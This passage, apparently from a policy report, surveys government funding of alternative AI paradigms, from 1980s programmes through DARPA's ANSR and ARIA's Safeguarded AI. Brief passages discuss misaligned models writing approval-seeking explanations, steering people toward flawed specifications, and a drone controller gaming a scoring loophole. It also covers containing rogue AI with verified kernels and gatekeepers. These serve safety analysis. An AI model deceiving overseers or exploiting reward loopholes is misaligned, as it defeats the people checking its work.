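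Roland and Shiman attribute the failure mainly to the parts never connecting. Each product needed several unfinished technologies to succeed at once. If a product needs five, and each has an independent 70% chance of arriving on time, the chance of getting all five on time is only about 17%. The managers also kept changing, and Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme. Schwartz's office cut its spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. DARPA then turned to high-performance computing for science and engineering and let the original goal drop without a public review, which Congress never requested.

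### Britain's Alvey Programme

*Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987) describes Alvey as a five-year, £350 million programme due to end in June 1988. The government paid a little over half and companies paid the rest. The programme's four main subjects were knowledge-based systems (the British term for expert systems and their relatives), chip design, software engineering and how people interact with computers. Margaret Thatcher's government chose this short list of technologies despite its dislike of picking industrial winners.

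Companies applied in groups, usually with university partners. They shared research that was still some distance from a product, then were each supposed to develop products alone. The programme was weakest at product development. Brian Oakley, who directed it from 1983 to 1987, argues in *Look Back in Alvey* that paying for research isn't enough to create a high-technology industry. He concedes that the programme apparently had less impact than it could have had, but credits it with closer links between companies and universities and a pool of skilled technologists. The official value-for-money report, the National Audit Office's *Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), came out three months before the programme's scheduled end, too early to judge how much of the research would reach the market.

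Trained people may have been the most useful result of these programs for a country that might later need to change paradigms, because a programmer can learn a new method more easily than a LISP machine can be put to a new use. In the United States, DARPA estimated in 1988 that Strategic Computing had helped produce 120 master's degrees and 100 doctorates in computer science.

### Three programmes with much the same idea

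| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Alvey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main period | 1982–92 | 1983–93 | 1983–88 |
| Budget | ¥54.15 billion | $1.0 billion | £350 million |
| AI | Logic programming with stores of knowledge | Expert systems, speech, language and vision | Knowledge-based systems, including logic programming |
| Hardware | Parallel machines for logic | Several kinds of parallel computer | Chip design and some parallel machines |
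| Who did the work | A central institute with staff from manufacturers | Universities, start-ups and defence companies under contract | Groups of companies and universities |
| Most lasting result | Research on parallel logic programming | Parallel computing, speech recognition and planning software | Skilled people and closer collaboration |

The American programme was the broadest. In 1987 DARPA invited proposals for new computer designs from anyone, received 38 and awarded 15 contracts worth $55.7 million. But all three governments were betting that intelligence would come from explicit knowledge and rules. Their programmes overlapped because Britain and the United States were both responding to Japan. *Fifth Generation Computer* describes a similar response by three European manufacturers, ICL, Bull and Siemens, which opened a joint research centre in Munich.

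The three countries' bets were only partly independent. Suppose an approach to AI had a 30% chance of working within ten years. With three unrelated approaches, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three countries backed the same approach and it worked for all of them or none, the chance would stay at 30%. The real programmes all faced the difficulty of writing down what experts know, and those that built special machines also faced falling prices for ordinary computers.

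Governments that each fund an "alternative" AI architecture would get less protection than they expect if they all followed the same trend. Counting their programs as separate hedges would be the same mistake as counting developers to judge how diverse today's AI systems are.

### Small sums for neural networks

The US Navy paid for Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s. Interest fell sharply after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed what simple perceptrons couldn't compute. The Office of Naval Research's *Cognitive and Neural Sciences Division 1988 Programs* records that the navy was still supporting related research two decades later. By then the field was reviving, and about 2,000 people attended a conference on neural networks in San Diego in summer 1987.

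That autumn, DARPA considered whether to take part, and Jasper Lupo, an official in a different DARPA office from Schwartz's, commissioned a five-month review. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) reports that the review's panels heard about 250 presentations. The physicist Richard Feynman gave the panels three questions that they repeated throughout: what good are neural networks, how do you know, and how well do other techniques do the same job?

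The panels looked at 77 applications, only four of which were in use, and examined 11 closely. The most successful was a single artificial neuron that steadied voice signals in nearly all long-distance telephone systems. Other results were promising but small. One network could tell the sonar echo of a metal cylinder from that of a rock 90% of the time, about as well as human operators and conventional methods. The panels partly blamed the shortage of applications on a lack of research funding.

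Their hardware forecast was too optimistic. They expected new technologies, including analogue, optical and gallium arsenide devices, to let networks process about 10¹² connections per second within five or six years. Affordable chips reached roughly that speed only around 2010, and they were ordinary silicon chips designed for video games. Cheap hardware made for a larger market thus revived neural networks, two decades after it had made LISP machines hard to justify.

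According to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, the study proposed spending more than $400 million over eight years, or about $50 million a year. DARPA approved much less. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported $33 million over 17 months, after which officials would review the results and decide whether to continue. That is about $23 million a year, roughly a quarter of Strategic Computing's average annual spending. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* called the effort a "seed grant" programme. The field was already popular again when the money arrived, so DARPA can't take much credit for sustaining neural network research through its worst years.

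Neural networks went out of fashion again in the 1990s, when other statistical methods often did better with the data and computers available. In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation funded mainly by governments, accepted a proposal from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception (CIFAR (2024)). It reportedly received about $10 million over ten years, about one-hundredth of Strategic Computing's budget. Hinton led it until 2014. The programme is now called *Learning in Machines & Brains*, and its CIFAR page lists renewals in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025.

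CIFAR's earlier history complicates the view that it was a far-sighted funder. Its first programme, which began in 1983, covered AI, robotics and society. CIFAR's *40 years* credits the programme with advances in computer vision and knowledge representation, which were mainstream subjects. Hinton joined in 1987. He has said that a CIFAR fellowship was part of the reason he came to Canada (CIFAR), and also that he would never have moved there without the organisation (Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019)). This is good evidence that CIFAR affected where the research took place, but much weaker evidence that the research would otherwise have stopped.

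Neural network research also continued outside CIFAR's programme. Yann LeCun developed networks that read handwritten digits at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, working in Germany and Switzerland, published the influential long short-term memory network in 1997. When Hinton and two of his students won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012, they also depended on gaming chips and a huge set of labelled images assembled by others. CIFAR probably sped up the revival by bringing scattered researchers together and giving them some standing. But most accounts of its importance come from CIFAR itself or from scientists it supported, and there is no way to test how the field would have developed without it.

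### Size, duration and exit

Even the large programmes spent little compared with private industry. An IBM official told Schwartz that the company had to spend a billion dollars a year, about ten times Strategic Computing's average annual budget, just to keep up with Japanese mainframe computers. Public funding on Strategic Computing's scale could support a few dozen research groups for decades, but it could not make a whole country's industry adopt a paradigm. A hedge that depended on industry-wide adoption would probably fail.

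Getting a large budget also meant making promises that a smaller programme could avoid. Cooper had to promise a robot vehicle to get his billion dollars, which made the programme depend on computer vision that didn't exist yet. CIFAR's researchers didn't have to deliver a product. According to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*, CIFAR funds its programmes for five years and renews most of them at least once, which gives researchers time but still lets the organisation stop. Long-term funding like this is easily lost. Canadian Healthcare Technology reported that Ontario promised CIFAR $4 million a year for five years in 2018, but a new provincial government ended the grant after one payment.

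Schwartz had a different rule for deciding when to stop. He said that DARPA should behave like a surfer, who waits for a wave and rides it, rather than a swimmer who struggles towards a fixed point against the current. This is a sensible way to get results from a limited budget, and he was right about the expert-system shells. But it would be a poor rule for a hedge, because the fastest-moving technology is usually the one that industry already funds. An agency following Schwartz's rule in the late 1990s would not have funded neural networks.

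A funder supporting an alternative architecture as a hedge therefore needs some other reason to stop. Commercial failure is a bad reason, since a hedge may have no market while the main paradigm works. Better reasons would be that the new system fails on the same cases as the mainstream ones, or that its developers have begun to copy those systems. The funder could write down such conditions at the start and publish the results at the end, which DARPA didn't do for Strategic Computing.

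### The bets that nobody remembers

The great success of CIFAR's bet on neural networks doesn't show that governments should make small, patient bets on unpopular ideas, since people tell the story of CIFAR because neural networks won. Bowen's *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, similarly contrasts the huge sums that Strategic Computing spent on AI with Tim Berners-Lee's invention of the web on almost no money, but most of the many other researchers who had almost no money in those years didn't invent anything like the web.

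Funding the paradigm that eventually succeeded wasn't enough either. *Fifth Generation Computer* mentions that MITI moved on in the 1990s to a neural-network project with a similar level of funding, probably the one known as Real World Computing. Japan had therefore invested heavily in neural networks well before most of the world, but it didn't lead the deep-learning boom because the computers and data available at the time were inadequate.

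Opinions of the approaches that lost could also change. Someone judging the 1980s programmes in 1995 might have called both expert systems and neural networks disappointments. Today, logic is used again in proof checkers and in the neurosymbolic systems that DARPA funds, though in a smaller role than ICOT imagined.

A fairer estimate of what small bets cost would include the failures. Suppose a government gives 20 unpopular approaches $10 million each over ten years, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming important. The government would spend $200 million for about a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. That is a fifth of what Strategic Computing cost, but twenty times the cost of the one project that people would remember. The chance would be lower if the approaches all needed the same thing, as many AI methods of the 1990s needed faster computers, because then most of them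 would fail together.

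## DARPA's programmes in explainable, assured and neurosymbolic AI

After Strategic Computing ended, DARPA kept funding research on logic and explicit rules, but increasingly to combine them with neural networks rather than as an alternative. It designed its more recent programmes to make military machines dependable, not to insure against misaligned frontier models. Even so, the programmes have tested several things that a hedge might need, including verified software, explanations for the people in charge, backup controllers and neurosymbolic AI.

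### How a programme runs

A DARPA programme usually lasts about four years. A programme manager, typically a scientist or engineer who joins the agency for a few years, publishes a call for proposals and picks several teams to try different approaches. The work is divided into phases, and each phase ends with tests against targets, often run by an independent organisation. DARPA can stop funding an approach that makes too little progress. Funding ends after the last phase, and the results stay in use only if someone else adopts them.

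DARPA's programme managers can leave before their programmes end. Sandeep Neema was in charge of Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a neurosymbolic programme, when DARPA (2022) announced it. Alvaro Velasquez had taken over by September 2023, when DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) named the chosen teams. Frequent changes of manager had hurt DARPA's earlier Strategic Computing programme, but ANSR's phases and targets were already in writing when Velasquez took over.

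### Verified software under attack

High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012, tested whether formal verification could protect vehicles from hackers. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. An important component was seL4, an operating-system kernel whose Australian developers had proved in 2009 that its code meets its specification. The kernel isolates programs from one another, so an attacker who takes over the camera software can't use it to alter the memory of the program that flies the helicopter, unless the designers gave the camera software permission.

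A hired team of hackers easily took control of the original systems. After the rebuild, the team had six weeks with Little Bird's software and could start from inside the camera's compartment. They could crash the camera software but never reached the flight controls.

The proof took about 20 person-years and covers fewer than 10,000 lines of code, in a program written to be provable. Nobody can yet do the same for a large neural network. But the kernel's protection doesn't depend on what runs inside a compartment, so it would also confine a misaligned AI from any paradigm. It would not correct bad permissions. If the designers of a hacking test mistakenly leave a route to the internet open, a verified kernel will not close it.

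seL4 is also the best example of a technology that outlived the funding. A foundation linked to the Linux Foundation has looked after it since 2020. DARPA deserves more credit for demonstrating the kernel on real aircraft than for creating it, since the proof came before the programme.

### Whether explanations help

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme ran from 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built systems that gave reasons for their outputs, a separate group studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. In a typical experiment, some people used an AI system with explanations and others used it without. The researchers compared how well the two groups did the task and predicted what the AI would do.

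The programme's managers and evaluator reviewed the results in *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program: A retrospective* (Gunning et al., 2021). Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong. Complicated explanations could make performance worse by taking up too much of the user's attention.

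That is encouraging for anyone who wants one AI to check another, because the person in charge has to recognise a real fault when the checker reports it. But the systems in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone. A misaligned model might write whatever explanation was most likely to win approval, and XAI's methods for measuring satisfaction and trust could then reward it. Some of the programme's software survives in the Explainable AI Toolkit, an open collection that the American company Kitware helped to build.

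### A simple controller in reserve

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, launched in 2017, dealt with vehicles that use machine learning. According to *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), DARPA's call for proposals for a later programme, Assured Autonomy produced tools that use proof and simulation to search for dangerous behaviour, monitors that detect when a learned component meets unfamiliar inputs, and recovery strategies. It also produced a framework for "assurance cases", which are structured arguments that engineers have found the main hazards and dealt with their causes.

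A drone could use the monitor and the recovery strategy together. If fog makes the camera's images unlike anything in the training data, the monitor detects the change and hands control to a simple conventional program that makes the drone hover or land. This is a small hedge that already works. The backup uses a different method from the main controller, and it can be far less capable because it only has to reach a safe state.

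DARPA complained that the backup took over too often. If the monitor has a 1% chance of interrupting each minute, an hour-long flight has only about a 55% chance of finishing without an interruption. The drone stays safe but may not complete its mission. Retraining the network on the cases it got wrong doesn't guarantee that it will get them right, and may not help it with new ones. DARPA therefore created ANSR to try to develop a main controller that failed less often.

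### What ANSR set out to build

In its 2022 call, DARPA gave a practical reason for looking beyond larger neural networks. Military machines often have little training data or computing power, and they have to work in unfamiliar places. DARPA also called industry's move towards models with hundreds of billions of parameters unsustainable. That prediction looks poor now that models such as Kimi K3 are several times larger, but the point about small onboard computers in drones doesn't depend on it.

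DARPA defined a system as trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It is robust to changes in its surroundings and to deliberate attacks. A drone should still recognise a car in snow, or when somebody has tried to disguise it.
- An assurance framework supports it, by gathering and analysing different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to a specification and to models of "fitness".

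None of these conditions mentions the system's aims, though the last would cover any that the specification states.

DARPA hypothesised that neural networks fail partly because they can't use background knowledge and treat each set of data as unrelated to the others. In one possible remedy it sketched, software would search between the usual adjustments to the network's weights for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations or short programs, that reproduces the same data. This symbolic description would guide the next adjustment, and the cycle would continue until the description stopped changing. As early evidence, DARPA cited a hybrid system that learned its policy as a short, checkable program and avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment.

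In the chosen reconnaissance task, a drone would explore a crowded city district alone and build a live map of the people and objects there. It would also carry an "effects" payload under human supervision. "Effects" is a military term that includes weapons.

| Phase | Planned length | Work | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 months | Separate systems for flying, recognising things and building the map | Simulation, in which each system gets ideal inputs or human help in place of the others |
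| 2 | 15 months | One system that does all three | Complete missions |
| 3 | 15 months | Improvement and handover | Live exercises at military sites, with feedback from soldiers |

DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement in performance. It projected that existing systems would recognise objects correctly about 60% of the time, given a moderate amount of training data. Accuracy can't rise tenfold from 60%, so for object recognition the target presumably meant cutting errors tenfold, from 40% to 4%. DARPA also wanted systems to lose less than 5% of their performance when evaluators changed a scene, for example by altering how the vehicles moved. If this means 5% of the original score, a drone that found 80% of its targets in familiar scenes would have to find more than 76% in the altered ones.

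### The teams and the simulator

DARPA chose eight organisations to develop the algorithms: Carnegie Mellon, Monash, Vanderbilt, three other universities, the research institute SRI International and the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace. Four of the eight also worked on assurance, so they were building both the AI and the methods for arguing that it is safe. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory was the outside evaluator. The call had asked the evaluator to act as a "red team" and try to break the claims of safety.

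Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) quotes Pentagon budget figures of $9.6 million for ANSR in 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and $4 million in 2026. The total of about $47 million is far less than it costs to develop one leading model. SRI's share is $5.4 million, according to SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*.

The company Systems & Technology Research worked with Microsoft on a simulator for the tests. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 9,000 variations on a drone's search for a car in a suburban neighbourhood, with changes in weather, camera noise and flight path. Along with the camera feed, the drone gets symbolic clues. These might be that the target car has a white garage on its right, that it is probably in the south-west of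 the area, and that certain streets are off limits for the next few minutes. Combining the clues with the images could let a system pick the right car from two identical ones, which would be difficult using the images alone.

### What the teams have published

The most informative result comes from *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), a Monash University paper in which a simulated drone had five minutes to find particular cars from descriptions such as "red SUV". Neural networks pick out the cars and judge their type and colour. A symbolic "world model" combines the sightings and rejects impossible ones, such as a car inside a wall. A conventional planner then decides which areas to search and for how long.

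| System | Cars found | Accuracy of final reports (F1, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: YOLO-World vision model and a standard planner | 29.6% | 4.4 |
| NEUSIS without its world model | 40.3% | 41.3 |
| Complete NEUSIS | 61.8% | 52.1 |

The symbolic part clearly helped, and much of the gain came from simple rules. A version of the world model that rejected impossible sightings but didn't combine sightings over time reached 59.8%. The world model also started with an accurate map of the neighbourhood's walls, trees and roads, which a drone in a real city might not have, so part of the gain may come from that extra information. The share of cars missed fell from 70% to 38%, well short of a tenfold reduction, although this was an early system and only one of several.

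In *Shrinking POMCP*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024) present a planner for the same kind of search. It divides the area into squares 20 metres wide, gives each a probability of containing a target, and simulates many possible routes. Replanning after every step would take too long, so the drone follows the best route through several unpromising squares and plans again only when it reaches a more promising one. They report significantly shorter search times than with alternative planners, also in simulation.

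Some of the money went into tools that other researchers can use on ordinary neural networks. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) lists ANSR among its funders. In that competition, developers compare programs that try to prove facts about how a neural network behaves.

No results for ANSR as a whole appear to be public. DARPA's *ANSR*, the programme's official page, gives aims and hypotheses but no findings, and the evaluator seems not to have published a report comparing the teams with the targets. The call gave January 2023 as the assumed start date, which would put the end of the live exercises around January 2027. Keno and colleagues expected to pass the technology on through tak.gov, a mapping system that soldiers and civilian agencies already use, but there is no public evidence yet that anybody has adopted it there.

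### CLARA and AI Quantified

DARPA has since started two programmes that continue parts of this work. Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) is the more direct successor to ANSR. In *CLARA*, DARPA criticises the usual industry practice of attaching a reasoning tool to a language model, and proposes building logic into the learning system instead. DARPA issued the call in February 2026 and planned to start work on 22 June (DARPA, 2026).

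Grosof (2026), the programme's manager, sets out a 15-month phase followed by a 9-month phase in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. In the first phase, each team must combine at least one kind of machine learning with at least one kind of automated reasoning. The system's answers must come with proofs that people can follow, and its error rate must be no worse than the best existing system's. In the second phase, teams must add another kind of machine learning, and the system must also learn from less data than existing ones need. Outside evaluators set problems for the teams to solve at "hackathons".

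Speed is a major obstacle, because exact reasoning about uncertain facts quickly becomes impossible as their number grows. A set of 600 yes-or-no statements has 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, more than 10¹⁸⁰, and in the worst case each needs its own probability. One remedy, in Grosof's example, is to divide the statements into 60 independent groups of ten. Each group has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so the software needs only 60 × 1,024 = 61,440 probabilities.

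The drawback is the assumption that the groups are independent. Suppose each group describes one depot in a supply chain, and one storm could close 20 depots at once. A model that treats the depots as independent will give that event a probability near zero, even though every step of its proof is valid. Designers can add the storm to the model, but only if they think of it.

Building the logic into the network also gives up the main advantage of a separate checker such as Lean's kernel, which is that it works with any model. If the rules and the network learn together, as in one of Grosof's examples, the network may learn reasoning shortcuts, and replacing the network could mean starting again.

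In May 2024, DARPA announced AI Quantified (AIQ), which studies mainstream generative AI rather than trying to replace it (DARPA, 2024). DARPA's *AIQ* notes that a model's answer may change when the question is merely reworded, so a good test score doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. Researchers are looking for mathematical guarantees of when a model will have a given ability and when it won't. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the company won a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing. Such guarantees could show a funder where mainstream models are weak, but they would reveal less about whether a model would use its abilities for the wrong purpose.

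### Better averages, unknown overlap

DARPA's stated targets for ANSR and CLARA compare new systems with existing ones on average accuracy, reliability and resistance to change. They don't include how often both fail on the same cases. HACMS, XAI and Assured Autonomy don't seem to have published a measurement of this either.

The published averages for NEUSIS and the baseline don't show how often both systems missed the same cars. The baseline missed 70.4% of the cars and NEUSIS missed 38.2%. If their failures were independent, the share of cars missed by both would be about 27%. If NEUSIS missed only cars that the baseline also missed, the share would be 38.2%, and the baseline would be useless as a backup for NEUSIS. If their failures overlapped as little as possible, the share would be only 8.6%, and together the systems would find more than 90% of the cars.

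There is some reason to expect these systems to overlap heavily with mainstream AI. NEUSIS recognises colours and types of car with CLIP, a model from OpenAI, and uses code written by a language model. Zhang and colleagues' system also relies on a vision-language model for visual recognition, and SRI says that its system combines "foundation models" (large general-purpose networks) with logic programming. Systems built this way inherit the mainstream models' mistakes in interpreting inputs.

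Measuring the overlap in failures would add little to the cost of such a programme, because the evaluators already have the test scenarios. They could run a mainstream model on all 9,000 and publish the results case by case. If each system failed on 10% of the scenarios and the failures were independent, both would fail on about 90. With the error correlation of 0.6 from the earlier example, both would fail on 576, which is far too many to attribute to chance.

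DARPA also asked ANSR's assurance teams to map an "assured region", the conditions in which a system provably meets its specification, and to estimate the risk outside it. If evaluators could do the same for a mainstream system, a funder could see the conditions in which neither system is assured. Two systems with large assured regions might still be a poor hedge if both regions excluded the same conditions, such as heavy snow.

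The simulator could also support a small test of misalignment. Cai and colleagues point out that their success rate doesn't properly penalise false reports, since a drone gets credit for a car if just one of its reports is right. A controller trained to maximise that score could learn to report every car it sees. Researchers could use this flaw for the loophole test suggested earlier for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, comparing an ordinary neural controller with a neurosymbolic one. If the symbolic rules didn't cover false reports, both controllers would probably learn to report every car.

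## ARIA, European agencies and philanthropy: what they fund now

DARPA funds new kinds of AI mainly to make military machines dependable. European agencies do so mostly to strengthen their countries' economies and make them less dependent on foreign companies. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is an exception, since it started its Safeguarded AI programme partly to protect people from AI that escapes human control. Within two years, however, the programme had moved away from building a safer route to powerful AI and towards building tools that check mainstream AI's work.

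### The first plan for Safeguarded AI

ARIA backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million and put David Dalrymple in charge. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan to test guaranteed safe AI on real problems. For example, an AI would control part of a power grid only after a "gatekeeper" had checked a proof that the risk of harm stayed below an agreed limit. Some teams would write the mathematical language and the proof checker, one organisation would train the AI, and other teams would apply the results to tasks such as managing supply chains.

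Dalrymple's largest hope was that, if the programme succeeded, rival countries and companies might agree to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers until they had defences against rogue systems. Using game theory, he thought each side would keep to the agreement if the others did, provided the wait was less than about 15 years and the restricted systems produced more than about 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI in the meantime.

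Dalrymple planned to start every AI component from a pre-trained frontier model rather than a new kind of neural network. He wanted to train separate copies of the model to describe the world, search for proofs and act. All the copies could therefore inherit the same fault from pre-training, and the proof checker and the people auditing the specifications would have to protect against it.

A separate organisation would have done the work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for proposals for the machine-learning work, offered a single £18 million grant to a British non-profit to pursue "an alternative R&D pathway toward safe and transformative AI". Companies and universities could take part only by setting up a non-profit with its own board. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million elsewhere. They needed strong security because Dalrymple thought the methods could make AI easier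 to misuse as well as less prone to accidents. The grant was far too small to train a frontier model from scratch, so its purpose was to find a safer way of using models that others had built.

### Why ARIA dropped the £18 million award

ARIA stopped the competition without choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He thought mainstream developers would soon supply many of the abilities the new organisation was meant to develop, and that ARIA would probably have rejected every applicant. When he told colleagues this, the chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and the chief executive agreed.

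Evidence from before and after the interview partly supports his forecast. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity projects, cites a 2025 test in which ordinary language models had to write programs and prove that the programs met their specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. In October 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported Anthropic's claim that its Claude model had proved safety properties of 123 open-source software libraries, with a separate program checking the proofs. Both results are about software, but the cancelled organisation was also meant to help describe physical systems such as power grids, which are harder to model.

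Better frontier models also don't supply an independent board or a public mission. Progress in the main paradigm is a poor reason to cancel a hedge, because a hidden flaw in more capable systems could do more harm. ARIA behaved like Schwartz's surfer at DARPA, who leaves a slow wave for a faster one. That makes sense for an agency trying to get the most from its research budget. The cancellation also removed less than £18 million worth of insurance, because the organisation would have built on a frontier model anyway.

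ARIA was more open about the change than DARPA was about the end of Strategic Computing. It explained its reasons within months, while the rest of the programme was still running, and published a new plan the following May.

### From safer AI to safer software

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it since before its launch, succeeded him as director. In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Her second reason for the change was that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely.

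ARIA adds on its *Safeguarded AI* programme page that it once thought developers might keep the most dangerous dual-use AI from becoming openly available, but no longer does. This change of view explains much of the new direction. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI of people who choose to use one. If careless or hostile users can run powerful AI without one, everyone else needs software that such systems can't break into.

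ARIA changed the applications accordingly. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, 2025) reports that nine teams had started work on uses of the gatekeeper. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. ARIA let the nine teams finish but cancelled the next phase, in which a few of them would have developed products. It then turned most of its attention to cybersecurity.

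The tools are meant for large numbers of AI agents working at once, whereas existing proof software is designed for people. In Ammann's plan, a shared database would store programs, specifications and proofs, and could refuse any change without a valid proof. Other software would show people the assumptions that most need their attention. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a planned £14.2 million for the software platform and its interfaces. ARIA had already chosen 22 theory projects, many in branches of mathematics such as category theory. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked at least seven of them as closed, which may only mean that they had finished.

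ARIA initially offered £20 million for cybersecurity but awarded £22 million, split among eight projects. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. The call set out an eight-week cycle in which a team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it meets its specification. An independent "red team" then attacks it for a week, and both sides' findings shape the next target.

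Dalrymple's favourite example was a firewall for the internet connections that control power grids and water systems. Its specification might require every message to a pump to carry the control room's digital signature. An AI would write the code and the proof, and a small kernel would check the proof. An attacker could then no longer slip a malformed message past the firewall, but could still trick an employee into handing over the signing key. ARIA estimates that the kinds of attacks proofs can stop account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks.

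ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme opened a funding call on 4 September 2026, according to its funding page, with a first deadline of 31 October and decisions due by 30 November. Innovate UK Business Connect puts the awards at £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. ARIA expected to fund only a few more projects through the call and reserved the right to fund none. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

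### How much insurance is left

The programme now depends even more openly on mainstream AI. In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann urged applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". ARIA expected teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle. A 15-month project would have about eight cycles, so computing could cost £1.6 million, roughly half of a typical award. Some of that money will probably go to the companies whose models a hedge is meant to protect against.

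ARIA argues that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI", because a kernel checks every proof. But a misaligned model could still steer people towards a specification with a gap in it, or fail to find proofs for the software that would restrain it. Ammann's open questions include whether developers' alignment methods will keep working as AI advances, and whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

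If a flaw forced people to withdraw those models, the programme's firewalls and operating systems that had already been proved correct would keep working. But its toolkit would lose the AI agents it was designed for, and further proofs would again depend on scarce human experts. ARIA is therefore funding protection against harmful AI of any paradigm, but hardly any work that could replace those models.

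That protection depends on how widely the software is used. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose again that the main paradigm has a 20% chance of causing serious harm, and that half of that chance involves breaking into computers. If verified software blocked a third of the break-ins, the chance of harm would fall to about 16.7%, below the 18% achieved by the backup programme. But if only one in ten vulnerable systems used the software, the chance would be about 19.7%. ARIA therefore judges applicants partly on how they plan to get their software into use.

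### Two British laboratories for new methods

UKRI comes closer to funding a different paradigm through its two laboratories. The Science of Fundamental AI Research (SOFAIR) Lab, led by University College London, will look for new architectures and AI that runs on widely available hardware. The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery (BOLD) Lab, led by Oxford, will work on new ways of learning, AI that cooperates with people, and robots. UKRI had planned to fund one laboratory with £40 million but raised the total to up to £60 million for two.

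SOFAIR's director, David Barber, said that current systems still give inaccurate answers and "often use similar underlying architectures", and he proposed new open-source models as the response. This is close to the argument from shared failure, but his concern was accuracy, and the benefit he named was less dependence on a few suppliers. A new architecture trained on the usual web text might improve accuracy and reduce that dependence but still share the unwanted goals of mainstream models.

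BOLD may be the more promising of the two for reducing misalignment, because a new learning method can change what training rewards. But it could also make misalignment worse, because agents that keep learning as they explore may find strategies that nobody foresaw, and their behaviour may change after a safety test. Whether BOLD reduces a shared risk will depend on the objectives its researchers choose.

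Each laboratory initially received about £8 million, so up to £44 million depended on an assessment that UKRI planned for autumn 2026. Its stated purpose was to confirm early progress and sound plans before UKRI released more money. Such a review is a good time to ask whether a new system fails on different cases from existing ones, although a laboratory a few months old would have little to test. UKRI could at least have required each laboratory to describe how it would measure this. At least £2 million of each laboratory's money goes to training ten or more doctoral students, who may be the most flexible part of the investment, as trained people were in the 1980s.

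### Germany's search for the next paradigm

Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation (SPRIND) is funding a competition with a larger budget than either British programme and no stated safety aim. SPRIND's *THE VISION* (2026) offers €125 million for new architectures, training methods and kinds of data, and rules out small improvements to existing designs. The goal is at least three European companies that can compete with the world's leading AI developers.

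SPRIND's *TEN TEAMS SELECTED FOR NEXT FRONTIER AI* (2026) names eight of the ten teams chosen that July and describes the funding stages. Each team gets up to €3 million. Up to six then get another €8 million each, and up to three of those get a final €15.5 million each. The stages cost at most €30 million, €48 million and €46.5 million, together almost the whole budget. An international jury decides who continues, and SPRIND takes no shares in the companies.

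To enter, a team had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in one important measure, such as how much data or energy a system needs, or how well it keeps learning. This test favours ambitious ideas but doesn't measure how they fail. A model that learned from a tenth of the usual web text could pass and still repeat the same popular myths. The test could also exclude a model that needed as much data as a transformer but never exploited loopholes in its rewards, even though that model would be far more useful as a hedge.

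The teams' methods differ widely. Some are building world models for robots, and others work on systems that learn from live sensor readings or update themselves with every interaction. One approach trains a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text or images. These weights are a new kind of training data, but the model could inherit the networks' faults along with their skills, so a funder seeking a hedge against shared failures would need to know which networks were used.

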